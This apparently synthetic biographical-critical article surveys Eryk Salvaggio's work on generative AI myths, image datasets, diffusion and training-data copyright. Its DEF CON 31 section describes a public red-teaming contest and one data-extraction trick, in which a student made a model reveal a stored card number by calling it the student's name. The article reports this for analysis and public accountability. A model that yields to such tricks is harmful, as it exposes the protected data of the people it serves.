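# Eryk Salvaggio's critique of generative AI myths and hype

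## Salvaggio's career, newsletter and teaching

Eryk Salvaggio is an American artist, researcher and writer who studies generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code from patterns in their training data. Throughout his films, essays and lectures, he argues that the usual ways of talking about AI hide the data, labour and human choices that go into it. In *Cultural Red Teaming*, an August 2023 essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he wrote that most companies explain their image generators by saying that they "imagine" or "dream". Someone who hears only this explanation has no reason to ask whose pictures went into the training data or who wrote the captions. Salvaggio calls such stories myths, by which he doesn't necessarily mean deliberate lies.

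Salvaggio came to AI through art. As a teenager in the 1990s he joined net.art, a movement of artists who treated the early web as a medium, and by 19 he had been invited to speak about it in Ghent and London, according to Gates Cambridge's *What is the role of genAI in the arts?* (2025). The CV on his website, Cybernetic Forests, lists a July 2002 New York Times article about a digital work on the September 11 attacks. He earned degrees in new media and journalism at the University of Maine (2010), then a master's in media and communications at the London School of Economics (2013) and another in applied cybernetics at the Australian National University (2022). Cybernetics is the study of feedback and control in machines and living things; the Australian programme applied it to AI and to computers that act on the physical world.

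Between his two master's degrees, Salvaggio worked in San Francisco from 2016 to 2020 for Swissnex, a Swiss government network that connects researchers, artists and start-ups. From 2022 to 2025 he advised the Siegel Family Endowment, a philanthropy, on emerging technology. He held a research fellowship at the Flickr Foundation in 2024. In January 2025, Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, named him one of nine fellows chosen from close to 700 applications (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025, *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*). That fellowship has ended, but he still writes for the publication.

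Since 2025 he has been a Gates Scholar at Cambridge, working on a PhD in digital humanities. He is also an affiliated researcher with a Max Planck group at the Bibliotheca Hertziana in Rome, which studies how AI and the history of seeing shape each other. He describes his doctoral project in Gates Cambridge's *Eryk Salvaggio*, calling generative AI "digital humanities in reverse". Archivists keep particular records and their context, whereas a generative model blends the records and produces something plausible in their place.

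None of these posts was at a company that builds large models. "My work isn't about coding, it's about decoding," he told CITY Magazine, a paper in Rochester, New York, in March 2022. His background is well suited to asking how a generated picture reflects the culture it came from. It gives him no special authority on what the next model will be able to do, so his technical claims need checking against other evidence.

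### The systems Salvaggio writes about

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It takes the words so far, calculates how likely each possible continuation is, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions or solve tasks. In his 2025 Cybernetic Forests essay *Human Literacy*, Salvaggio attributed a chatbot's choice of words to "probability and chance and a bit of human fine-tuning". "A bit" understates the role of the later training, which is a large part of why current models can write working software.

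A diffusion model makes images, video or sound by starting from noise (random values, like the static on an old television) and removing it step by step. During training, software adds noise to existing pictures, and the model is trained to recover them. Salvaggio compared this to stargazing in a talk to hackers, which he published as Cybernetic Forests' *The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!)*. Someone told that the Big Dipper is overhead will look for it and sort of find it. Similarly, the user of a diffusion model gives it pure static, tells it falsely that this is a damaged picture of flowers, and has it repair the picture. Each request starts from fresh static, so the model rarely reproduces a picture from its training data. Salvaggio was wary even of saying that the model had "learned" what flowers look like, which he called "a very human word" for a statistical analysis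 of how noise spreads across images.

A prompt is the user's request, usually a typed phrase such as "flowers at night". Training data, or a dataset, is the collection of texts, images or other files from which developers build a model. For a large image generator, it contains billions of captioned pictures. In *Love in a Time of Cholera*, the first lecture of his course on AI images, Salvaggio compared gathering data to taking a news photograph. A photographer at a sports riot frames the couple on the ground and leaves out the gravel, which was also there. Whoever assembles a dataset similarly decides what matters, and even billions of items are only a sample.

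### Cybernetic Forests

Most of this thinking appeared first in Cybernetic Forests, the free newsletter that shares its name with Salvaggio's website. According to Reletter's page of newsletter statistics, the newsletter began on the publishing platform Substack in about 2021. On the original welcome page, Salvaggio promised weekly readings "blending art, technology, nature and society". He said he was sceptical of "hype, PR and market news" and equally uninterested in "de facto contrarianism".

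Early issues of Cybernetic Forests covered ecological subjects. As a student in Australia, Salvaggio wrote a program that turned readings from GPS sensors on birds into music, and he described it in *The Cybernetic Forest Synthesizer* as a lesson in the limits of encoding nature as digital information. His 2021 article about the work, "The Bird is not the Migration Data", appeared in the journal Patterns. Much of his later criticism of AI makes the same distinction between a thing and the data about it. Other issues covered electricity and mushrooms, and an album of music made with fungi.

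Image models became the newsletter's main subject in the winter of 2022–2023. In November 2022 Salvaggio looked back on photography made with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, and by February 2023 was asking why diffusion models could draw neither hands nor static. Salvaggio turned to language models within weeks, calling them "fundamentally anthropocentric" in the issue of 26 March 2023. The next issue, on 2 April, was titled "Fear of AI is Profitable".

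In 2025 Salvaggio ran a series on what machine-written text is. Cybernetic Forests' *We're on Ghost Now* sums up his position, which is that a language model can't take part in language for the same reason that "a dog can go to church, but a dog cannot be Catholic". His posts from October and November 2026 turn to the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper (which likened language models to parrots stitching words together by chance), the welfare of AI models, and the idea of AI that builds its own better successor. The latest deals with tool calls, the instructions that an AI agent (a model set up to carry out a series of actions) uses to operate other software.

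The newsletter moved from Substack to Ghost, a rival publishing system, in November 2024, around the US election. In *A Short Note on Subscriptions*, written in August, most likely in 2023, Salvaggio reported passing 1,000 readers, "just a handful" of them paying. That is a small audience, and his work has reached more people through other outlets, talks and exhibitions.

### Red teaming at DEF CON 31

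One of those exhibitions brought Salvaggio to the AI Village at DEF CON, the world's largest hacker conference, held every summer in Las Vegas. From 10 to 13 August 2023, the Village hosted a public contest in "red teaming" the AI companies' models. A red team attacks a system to show its owners where it is weak. With a language model, that usually means getting it to produce output its makers meant to prevent.

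Salvaggio was at the contest as founder of the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group, or ARRG!, a loose network of artists who deliberately misuse AI tools to show how they work. With the artists Caroline Sinders and Steph Maj Swanson, he showed video works at the entrance to the contest room, including some of his own made from noise. One of Swanson's films used deepfakes to mock the dealings between government and AI companies at the event. AI Village's *DEFCON 31 Talks* also lists Salvaggio as moderator of a 55-minute panel, "Creative Misuse of AI Systems". He did not run the contest, but he had the title of honorary co-chair of the Village's demo committee, which ARRG! (2023) explained as a way to make sure the equipment was in place. The group otherwise had no say in the event and no ties to the companies supplying models.

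Other people organized the contest, called the Generative Red Team. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury billed it as the largest live AI hacking event ever in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability supplied models, and the White House and the EU sent observers. The argument for opening such tests to the public is that anyone can take part. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), David Karnowski, a community college student who had come for the contest, explained that the search for harmful output is "done through language, not through code".

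Salvaggio teaches game design, and in Cybernetic Forests he read the contest as a game whose rules reveal its priorities. Players queued for a laptop, then had 50 minutes to choose tasks from a list, try them on models with code names, and send successful transcripts to a human judge for points. Easy tasks earned about 20 points, and harder ones earned more. Players also had a list of known attacks. One task was to extract a fictitious credit card number. A student did this by telling the model that the stored number was the student's name, then asking for that name.

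Sessions were timed and players were ranked on a leaderboard, so they were likely to score higher by quickly repeating known attacks than by trying to invent a new one. Some players also came back under a new ID and reran attacks that had worked before. Salvaggio would have preferred small groups with no time limit, each working on one original attack, though he admitted that this might have produced nothing.

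This is a serious objection, because AI Village later described the aim of the 2023 contest as solving "the discovery problem" in the evaluation of machine learning. But Salvaggio was inferring the contest's results from its rules. He wrote within days of the event, months before anyone expected findings, and said that nobody yet knew what the organisers had learned. The design also allowed some unexpected findings. Salvaggio reported that the researcher Avijit Ghosh had found that at least one model failed to recognise caste in India as a form of discrimination.

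Salvaggio had expected the hackers behind the contest to oppose AI on principle. He found no such opposition in the programme, though many of the people he met had sharp criticisms. He concluded that security experts see a language model as a target that someone may attack, while he and his colleagues saw it as a source of harm. The credit card task fits the security view, and a patch can deal with it. But a model that repeats stereotypes from its training data is working much as its makers built it to, and Salvaggio thought red teaming could only "patch over" such flaws.

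He proposed that artists act instead as a "social red team" that tests the story a company tells about its product and asks whether anyone needs the product. He conceded that the idea might be self-aggrandising. By his account, ARRG! got very little attention from the most important people in the room but a lot from most of the other visitors.

He criticized the companies most. Volunteers were finding faults that the companies had introduced, on terms the companies had set, and any company could withdraw its model if things went badly. He compared this to people on the coast having to clean up an oil spill. He still thought the work was worth doing because someone had to do it, and he called the event "the bare minimum" the companies could offer. His charge that the companies were not doing such testing themselves goes too far, since they had their own red teams, which his essay calls "quite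 small". His complaint about the terms holds up better, because adding volunteers does not change who picks the models or who decides what to fix.

Salvaggio hoped the contest would be the start of public accountability, and AI Village announced a third edition in May 2025. Some hackers had lost patience by then. The first major section of DEF CON's report on its 2024 conference was titled "AI Redteaming is Bullshit".

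### AI literacy and human literacy

Many of the visitors who stopped at the ARRG! screens had never typed a prompt, and many did not know how the systems worked. That spring, Salvaggio had taught people in roughly the same position in "Critical Topics: AI Images", an undergraduate course at Bradley University in Illinois. He later put the lectures online for free. The sixteen classes cover topics from the history of computer art to advertising. In one, students examine the contents of an image dataset. Another covers content moderators and other people whose work is obscured by the word "automated".

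In the course's opening lecture, Salvaggio told students that AI images are "exciting, and fun, and sometimes, almost magical", and that knowing how a system works helps a designer steer it. He wanted them to be able to explain why they were using AI instead of a camera to make a picture.

Salvaggio reports on the course's web page, *Critical Topics*, that its users range from high school students to career academics. He also thanks metaLAB, a research group at Harvard and the Free University of Berlin, for recommending the course in its AI Pedagogy Project, a collection of resources for instructors. Salvaggio has been a metaLAB researcher, so this is partly a recommendation from colleagues. It shows that teachers could find the course, but not how much anyone learned from it.

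Salvaggio's 2025 essay "Human Literacy" extends the question of purpose well beyond pictures. He grants that AI literacy includes knowing what to type into the box and how to make sense of the output, and he describes human literacy as knowing why you are typing. His first reason for valuing human literacy is practical. A person who doesn't know how writing or coding works can't tell what the AI has done, or where to make something of their own out of it.

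His larger reason concerns how readers find meaning in text. He writes that some of the best advice he ever had was a note in broken English on a shop door, asking customers to close it slowly. It struck him as profound because of what was going on in his life at the time. A chatbot's sentence can strike someone the same way with no intelligence behind it, because the reader supplies the meaning. A reader who understands this can take comfort from the sentence without imagining that a person wrote it. Salvaggio fears for readers who don't understand it and retreat into a story that the chatbot keeps confirming.

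GCDI's *Thoughts on Situating AI Literacy*, from a digital research group at the City University of New York, describes the vocabulary that has grown up around training people to use AI tools, such as "prompt engineering" and "vibe coding". These terms imply a skill in getting a system to produce a result the user already wants, such as a website or a travel itinerary. Such training doesn't cover whether the result is worth wanting.

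There is still a good case for such training. It saves people time, and employers ask for it. It also makes people better critics, since those who have never made a model fail have to rely on other people's accounts of its mistakes. Salvaggio counted the lessons in attack methods among the successes of the DEF CON contest, and he founded ARRG! on the principle that getting "our hands into the guts of systems" leads to understanding them. His own art takes considerable skill with prompts.

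Salvaggio says outright that human literacy is part of AI literacy, and he objects to a curriculum that cuts one to make room for the other. The essay gives no evidence that students of poetry handle chatbots any better, but its approach does stay relevant as tools change. Tricks for prompting DALL-E 2, the image generator his students used in 2023, are of little use now, while the question of who chose the training pictures applies just as well to the models that replaced it.

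## What generated images and noise reveal

Salvaggio's *How to Read an AI Image*, published on Cybernetic Forests in October 2022 and revised in August 2024, opens with the claim that every AI-generated image "is an infographic about the dataset". An infographic is a chart or map that turns figures into a picture. In the first lecture of his course, Salvaggio set a generated picture of a kissing couple beside John Snow's map of the 1854 cholera epidemic in London. Snow worked from tables of deaths, which recorded sick people in real streets, and someone decided what to leave out at each stage. The generated picture was made in similar stages. People kissed or pretended to, other people photographed and captioned them, and a model turned the collection into a new picture.

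Salvaggio admits that the comparison has a weakness. Each mark on Snow's map stands for a case, so a reader can count the cases. AI images have no key or axes, and he calls them "unlabeled maps".

### Reading a picture back to its data

*How to Read an AI Image* (Salvaggio, 2023), the journal version of the essay, offers a method for reading these maps, adapted from how media scholars analyse films and advertisements. The researcher starts with one picture that catches the eye, describes it literally, then generates more from the same prompt. Nine fit neatly in a grid, but Salvaggio recommends 18 or 27 and has sometimes made 90 to 120. At this stage the researcher picks striking pictures over random ones, because the aim is to work out what was striking about them.

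The researcher then lists what recurs in the sample and what is missing or distorted, and asks what the training data would have to contain, or lack, to produce each item. The researcher treats each answer as a hypothesis and checks it against the training data, or the nearest available substitute, and against the company's content rules. Finally, the researcher generates a new sample, selects images from it at random this time, and counts how many fit the hypothesis.

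That last step makes the method a test, since a sample chosen for a pattern will show that pattern. But Salvaggio weakens it in the 2024 edition, where he writes that images which contradict a theory do "not undermine claims about what is weak or strong" in the data, because ten good pictures among 2,000 bad ones are still a weak signal. This is true of a ratio that lopsided, but he never says what ratio would count against a theory, and someone needs to decide that before looking at the images. The original 2022 text of Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image* is more modest and offers "insights, not real statistical claims".

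### Faces and kisses

The first case study began with StyleGAN, a program from the chipmaker NVIDIA that generates portraits of people who don't exist. Salvaggio wanted a varied set of its faces for Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's image library, but he had to generate hundreds of pictures of women before he got a convincing one of a Black woman. Black women's faces often came out warped or less detailed. He guessed that the training set included few Black women, and he could check because NVIDIA had published the set, which contained 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr.

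In Cybernetic Forests' *This Black Woman Does Not Exist*, Salvaggio reports finding 102 pictures of Black women in four folders of about 4,000 pictures, or 2.55%. Four other folders held 1,152 pictures of white women, or 28.8%, about eleven times as many. He gave a margin of error of 2%, which is right for a share near half, but for 2.55% it's closer to 0.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. He judged race by eye and warned readers that this was "a late night curiosity", not peer-reviewed work. The journal paper applies the method to the successor program, StyleGAN2, and again reports that the hypotheses matched the training data.

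The count proves scarcity, and scarcity likely caused the distortions, but that cause is unproven. Badly exposed photographs of dark skin, for example, could have a similar effect. Settling the matter would require training the same program on sets of faces that differ only in their racial mix.

The second case was harder, because OpenAI never released the pictures behind its generator DALL·E 2. Salvaggio asked for "studio photography of humans kissing" and studied nine results. Every couple was a man and a woman, and only one was multiracial. Skin and studio lighting looked right, but the lips didn't, and the couples seemed to hesitate, as if an invisible barrier stood between them. (He notes that he exaggerated the pictures in the online edition for illustration, but not those in the journal.)

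Salvaggio first considered whether OpenAI's training data lacked pictures of people kissing, or of gay couples. That data was closed, so he searched LAION, an open dataset used to train rival models, where "kissing" returned almost only images of women kissing women. If OpenAI's data were similar, DALL·E 2 should have produced too many lesbian couples, so he looked at the content rules instead. DALL·E 2 drew two men kissing on request, but responded to a request for two women kissing with a warning about explicit content.

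Salvaggio inferred that OpenAI's filter had classified pictures of women kissing as pornography and removed them before training. This inference has some support, because OpenAI reported in its documentation that an early filter for sexual content had reduced the number of women in generated images overall.

Still, this is much weaker evidence than the count of faces. Salvaggio got the warning from a single prompt and didn't try more because he feared that OpenAI would ban him. The warning shows a rule about what users could request, and the 2024 edition goes rather far in calling it "very clear evidence" of OpenAI's attitude. Salvaggio could only guess what OpenAI had removed from the training set, and he offers two other explanations for the awkward kisses: stock photographs of actors pretending to be couples, and the trouble image models had with lips and hands. Nine pictures are also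 too few to settle much. If one in ten of DALL·E 2's kissing couples had been same-sex, a random nine would include none of them 39% of the time. With 90 pictures, the chance falls below one in ten thousand.

Salvaggio could open StyleGAN's training set and find out that he was wrong, but with DALL·E 2 he could only choose the most plausible of several explanations.

### Current image models

The best support for the infographic thesis comes from research that starts with the data rather than the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in an open dataset. They then measured how often men and women appeared alongside particular categories in the captions. A straight-line fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion, an open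 image generator, and in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. So much of the gender bias in these models follows the data. The rest must come from something the counts miss, and the calculation requires access to the dataset.

Commercial systems add steps between the dataset and the picture. In *How to Read a Generative AI Image System*, Salvaggio (2023) separates four layers: the data, the interface, the image, and the wider media in which people learn what images mean. He notes that companies intervene twice at the interface, once when the user enters a prompt and again when the system returns a picture. Offert and Phan (2024) describe how one user exposed the first kind of intervention by giving DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". It returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman" and "black", which OpenAI had apparently added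 to the prompt.

A language model now often rewrites the whole request. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They sent each prompt in English without naming a country, then again for 31 pairings of language and place, such as a living room in Italy, in Italian. The rewritten prompts for the United States were the closest to the version with no country. For non-Western places, the rewrites added a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary that recurred across unrelated subjects.

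To see whether this affected the pictures, they gave original and rewritten prompts to two open models that have no rewriting step. They concluded that the rewriting causes some of the stereotyping. This part of the study covered only English prompts, about four countries, with rewrites from one of the three systems. Rewriting is still a serious problem for anyone who uses Salvaggio's method on a commercial product. A generated living room full of Italian clichés may show what a language model adds to the word "Italy" and very little about the photographs in the image model's training set.

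The method can accommodate prompt rewriting, since Salvaggio listed "system interventions" among the possible causes from the start. Developers can usually get the rewritten prompt through a programming interface, though website users can't see it. Anyone reading images from a current model should get that text first, or use an open model with rewriting switched off. Some open models also rewrite prompts. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) reproduces the default instructions that one of them, SANA1.5, gives a language model. They call for "detailed visual descriptions", so the language model may well add an age or skin colour that the user left out.

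Later training may also be a cause. Developers can steer an image generator with a reward model, a program that scores pictures roughly as human raters would. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tests whether this steering changes the gender and race of the people in the pictures.

Researchers can more easily check the narrower question of whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) tests a technique for this on pairs of similar pictures, one from the training set and one from outside it, so the right answer is known in advance. Salvaggio's readings of closed models can't be checked against known answers in this way.

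### How diffusion works

Salvaggio compares diffusion to rain falling on an ink drawing. From the smears, someone might work out where the drops landed and what the drawing showed. The arithmetic is simple enough to do for a single pixel. During training, software mixes random values into a picture by this rule:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the pixel's original brightness, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and xₜ is its value after t steps. The Gaussian noise, ε, is a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The value aₜ sets how much of the original remains, and the designers choose it to fall from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases.

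For example, a light pixel might start at x₀ = 0.8 and be mixed with the random number −0.5. Partway through, with aₜ = 0.64, the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34, a medium grey. Near the end, with aₜ = 0.01, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.995 × (−0.5), or about −0.42, and almost nothing of the original is left.

The model receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates ε for every pixel. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of that estimate. Suppose it estimates −0.4 for the grey pixel when the true value is −0.5. Running the rule backwards gives (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.8 = 0.725, slightly darker than the original 0.8.

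To generate an image, the software starts with pure static and repeatedly makes the same kind of estimate, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end.

Under the formula for adding noise, the software draws each pixel's random number separately, whatever the picture shows. Salvaggio is therefore mistaken when he writes that noise spreads more slowly into areas where similar pixels cluster. Large, even shapes stay recognisable for longer because many neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

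His claim that the model steers toward "the most average cat" also needs qualification. Because training penalises squared error, the estimate at each step is a kind of average of all the pictures that could lie behind that static. But the finished picture is not an average. Averaging every cat photograph would produce a brownish smudge, whereas each random start leads to a particular cat. Common kinds of cat turn up more often than rare ones, which is enough to support the infographic thesis. But most systems also push the picture harder toward the prompt than the data alone would, which makes the rare kinds even rarer, so something can be missing from the pictures even though it is in the dataset.

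### Asking for noise

Diffusion models work by removing noise, so Salvaggio wondered what one would do if he asked it for noise. In *Navigating the Age of AI Noise*, a Phantom Power interview from about early 2025, he describes prompting for things like television static. He always got abstract pictures with visible structure instead of plain static.

He explains this as a paradox inside the machine, in which CLIP checks the picture at every step, recognises noise and accepts it, and then the other half of the system removes the noise. Stable Diffusion has no such check. Its text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the noise estimates. A simpler explanation is that the model was trained to turn static into clean pictures, and the words "Gaussian noise" give it little guidance about what picture to make. Salvaggio's conclusion that these machines "literally cannot make noise"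 is too strong, because a model trained on plenty of captioned static might manage it. A chatbot that can run code can already produce perfect static with a few lines.

The experiment shows that the models he tried failed at a request that is trivial for ordinary software, and that the failure has a recognisable look. Salvaggio's interpretation went beyond this finding in his 2024 talk at ACMI, Australia's museum of screen culture, where he called these pictures the residue of a system "set adrift without data about the past". But the training data shaped every number in the model, and the model uses those numbers to generate an image whatever the prompt is.

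His own artwork suggests the opposite, that training data may be present even in abstract images. *Sensual Noise* (Salvaggio, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion's blurring of pictures that its content filter flags as sensitive. While collecting results for "Gaussian Noise", Salvaggio noticed that the filter had blurred many of them, though they showed nothing. He then added "Human Sensuality" to the prompt, gathered more blurred abstractions and joined them into a silent video. He writes that their colours and contours are perhaps a "collective visualization" of the data that LAION connects with sensuality.

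The work demonstrates only that the filter blurs some pictures in which no person can find a body. Salvaggio doesn't report how often this happened, and the second prompt mentioned sensuality, which made blurring more likely. He also considers that the pictures may seem suggestive only because viewers know a filter blurred them, which is probably the better explanation.

*SWIM* (2024) is less of an experiment. Over nine minutes, archival footage of a woman swimming dissolves into the same kind of AI-generated glitch. This fairly depicts one half of training, in which images are broken down into noise. The archive had labelled the footage as erotic entertainment, and Salvaggio argues that its male gaze is connected to the automated analysis of bodies that makes deepfake pornography possible, though *SWIM* can't test that argument.

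### "The Age of Noise"

*SWIM* accompanied the ACMI talk, "The Age of Noise", in which Salvaggio (2024) builds a theory of culture on the same material. Its premises run roughly as follows:

1. Information used to be scarce, and much of the history of computing is the history of removing noise from circuits and phone lines.
2. The internet and social media then produced more information than anyone can take in, and information that nobody can make sense of is noise.
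3. AI developers collected this material as datasets, which strip away the context that archives keep.
4. Diffusion training dissolves the pictures into literal static, and generation shapes fresh static to fit patterns from the past.
5. The results are hypothetical pictures, true to the data but not to the world, and they add to the flood.
6. People will turn to AI to manage the flood, but AI works by abstraction and prediction, so it will repeat whatever the old records left out.

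He concludes that artists, curators and policymakers should restore context, and that they should treat training data with the responsibility they owe an archive.

The talk uses "noise" in two senses. In the fourth premise it means random numbers, and in the second and fifth it means an excess of legible material. Salvaggio calls it "a slippery word" and enjoys the overlap, but noise in one sense is not evidence of noise in the other. A language model can flood a website with text without turning anything into static, and a diffusion model can work from random numbers while making only one picture a week. Training also adds the static to copies, and Salvaggio grants that the originals still exist. The parallel works as a metaphor, but his argument about lost context and volume has to stand without it, and mostly can.

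The claim that a generated picture is noise is also hard to reconcile with his older thesis that it is an infographic. The talk's fifth premise partly resolves this, because a picture can be useless as a record of the world and still be informative about its data. Whether the picture counts as noise then depends on what someone is trying to find out.

ArXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, is a good test case for noise in the sense of excess. It capped submissions in October 2026.

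This fits Salvaggio's second premise well. The papers aren't random, and a specialist could read any one of them, but the cap suggests that there are too many for the people who have to check them. It doesn't support the fourth premise at all. The cap applies to good and bad papers alike, and a large number of papers doesn't show that they are bad, since AI also helps people do good research faster.

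AI might do better, because it can also filter and find things. Salvaggio fears this use in his sixth premise, and he has a point when the task is prediction. In his example, records of home ownership leave out the homes that Black families could not buy, so a system that predicts from those records will repeat that exclusion. But software can also search what already exists. Salvaggio told the ACMI audience that nobody looked through LAION's billions of pictures because nobody could. Girrbach and colleagues came close to doing so with a smaller LAION dataset, using software to label people in more than 107 million pictures. They found that the data disproportionately linked men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, with crime.

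This finding is the kind Salvaggio wants, but it relied on the kind of flattening he objects to, since the software sorted people into seven racial categories. Two people checked a sample of 648 pictures by hand. On race, the software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.638 against 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement). Similar tools could help arXiv's moderators sort submissions, though the moderators would still have to decide which papers to accept.

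## Six myths of generative AI and the dispute over training data

In *Challenging The Myths of Generative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press on 29 August 2024, Salvaggio (2024) turned from generated pictures to the stories people tell about the systems that make them. The essay sorts six myths into three groups, about control, intelligence and the future. He introduced it in his newsletter as *The Stubborn Myths of Generative AI*, and explained that these assumptions shape conversations even among people who know they are problematic.

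A myth in this sense usually starts as convenient shorthand. Engineers say that a model "learns" because the word is quicker than describing the statistics, and their colleagues know what it means. Customers and lawmakers hear the same word without that background. In Pondering AI's *AI Myths and Mythos with Eryk Salvaggio*, an interview from about late 2024, Salvaggio said that builders' shorthand can do harm once it is used outside design meetings.

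A myth can be partly true. Salvaggio also asks who benefits from each one, which is useful to know but can't show that a belief is false. A drug company profits from the claim that its drug works, even when the claim is true. His own description of a language model as a "compression algorithm" is also a metaphor and needs the same checking.

### Productivity and prompts

The productivity myth is the belief that AI saves time, and that anything people spend time on is therefore worth automating. Salvaggio's example is an advertisement in which a father has Google's chatbot Gemini write his daughter's letter to an Olympic athlete, so the girl never works out what she wanted to tell her hero. Salvaggio thinks the myth serves the companies selling the tools. He adds that some automation does little to increase output and mostly concentrates wealth.

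For evidence about time, he cited a survey by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, which found that 96% of executives expected AI to raise productivity, while 77% of employees said it had increased their workload. Those figures are now out of date, because the employees were describing the tools of 2024, before AI agents could do long jobs largely on their own.

The newer evidence is mixed. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. But Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), described translating about 535,000 lines of code into another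 programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic owns Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, so Sumner isn't neutral. Still, a rewrite of that size would normally take a team many months.

These findings are compatible. AI is especially well suited to rewriting software, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can test one against the other. Most office work has no such check, and a company gains little from drafting a report in minutes if the report then waits a week for approval. The general claim that AI saves no time is now wrong, at least about programming. The claim that AI has made the whole economy much more productive still lacks support, though nobody knows what growth would have been without it. Salvaggio's objection about the letter still holds in either case, because it concerns writing that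 helps a person grow, which was never the purpose of rewriting Bun.

The prompt myth is the belief that a user's request controls what the system does. Salvaggio blames the chat window, which people associate with someone reading and answering their messages. In his view, the myth helps vendors because customers want to pay for a reliable system rather than a game of chance.

It also hides how companies' software rewrites prompts, a practice Salvaggio named "shadow prompting" in 2023, as Offert and Phan note. In spring 2024, testers for Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* typed "generate a banana" into DALL·E 3, which first expanded this into a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, such rewriting helps people get better pictures and enforces the company's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures.

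Users still have a good deal of control. For *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to reproduce a target picture with DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3, without telling them which they were using. DALL·E 3's pictures came somewhat closer to the target, and about half of the improvement was due to its users writing longer and more descriptive prompts. However, automatically rewriting the prompts cut DALL·E 3's advantage by about 58%. That last result supports Salvaggio better than his own argument that artists wouldn't spend hours honing prompts if prompts worked, since violinists also practice for hours and still control their instruments.

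Salvaggio considers the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers part of the same myth. A language model on its own does generate likely words instead of retrieving a record, but he went too far in the interview when he called an accurate answer "kind of a coincidence". A model trained on thousands of texts that put Paris in France will get this right nearly every time because of those texts. Many chatbots now also search the web and cite what they find, which he had already credited to the "more competent companies" in 2024.

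### Does a model have a right to learn?

The learning myth has the largest stakes because people use it to argue about who may use whose work. It holds that a model learns from books and pictures as a person does, so companies should be as free to train models as students are to read. Salvaggio objects that a student has a mind before going to school, whereas a language model doesn't exist until training has produced it. In his view, what companies call learning is people selecting data and software finding patterns in it. He compares this to moths, which may be said to have "learned" their wing patterns through natural selection, although they were not educated. Society protects human learning because it values human minds, and he sees no reason to extend that protection to the manufacture of a product. He argues that the myth serves AI companies by making data seem abundant and free and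 by hiding the people who label it.

His premise is mostly right. Before training, there is only a program whose numbers are set at random, and it can't do anything useful. But the order of events can't support his argument, because developers train models in several rounds, and a model already exists by the second. Suppose a company trained a model only on out-of-copyright books, then trained it further on last year's novels. Like the student, the model would have existed before it learned from those novels, and the novelists would still have the same objection.

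The point about value is stronger. Children have a claim to an education because their lives matter, and "it learns too" is a poor reason to give software the same claim. But this doesn't settle what the people who build the software may do. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) gives the freedom to learn to them and to anyone else who uses AI. He argues that if people can lawfully reach a page, they may read it, analyse it and build on it. His precedent is the search engine, which copies web pages to make an index and never had to negotiate with every publisher. This precedent doesn't depend on software learning like a child. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI start-ups, and he worries that licensing would hurt small companies most. But his argument fits Salvaggio's own account, in which companies gather the data and the model is just the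 result.

The comparison with students therefore doesn't give companies permission to use the data, but that doesn't prove they may not use it. The case against training needs another basis. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025), a blogger's defence of training, sums up the opposing view as a complaint that corporations took work without consent or payment and made a product that competes with the workers. That complaint can provide one, because it doesn't depend on how a model is created. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* even accepts that AI systems learn, but still proposes an exclusive right to license training, a "learnright", because machines process work so much faster and more cheaply than people do.

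In *Context, Consent, and Control* (June 2024), Salvaggio made the fallback argument that even a right to learn would imply no right to monetize the learning "at the expense of others". People such as lawyers do make money from what they read, so the argument depends on the phrase about expense.

### What the courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, William Alsup accepted the comparison between training AI and teaching people. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to competing books. Two days later, in a suit against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison. He wrote that teaching children to write was "not remotely like" building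 a product that one person could use to generate countless competing works.

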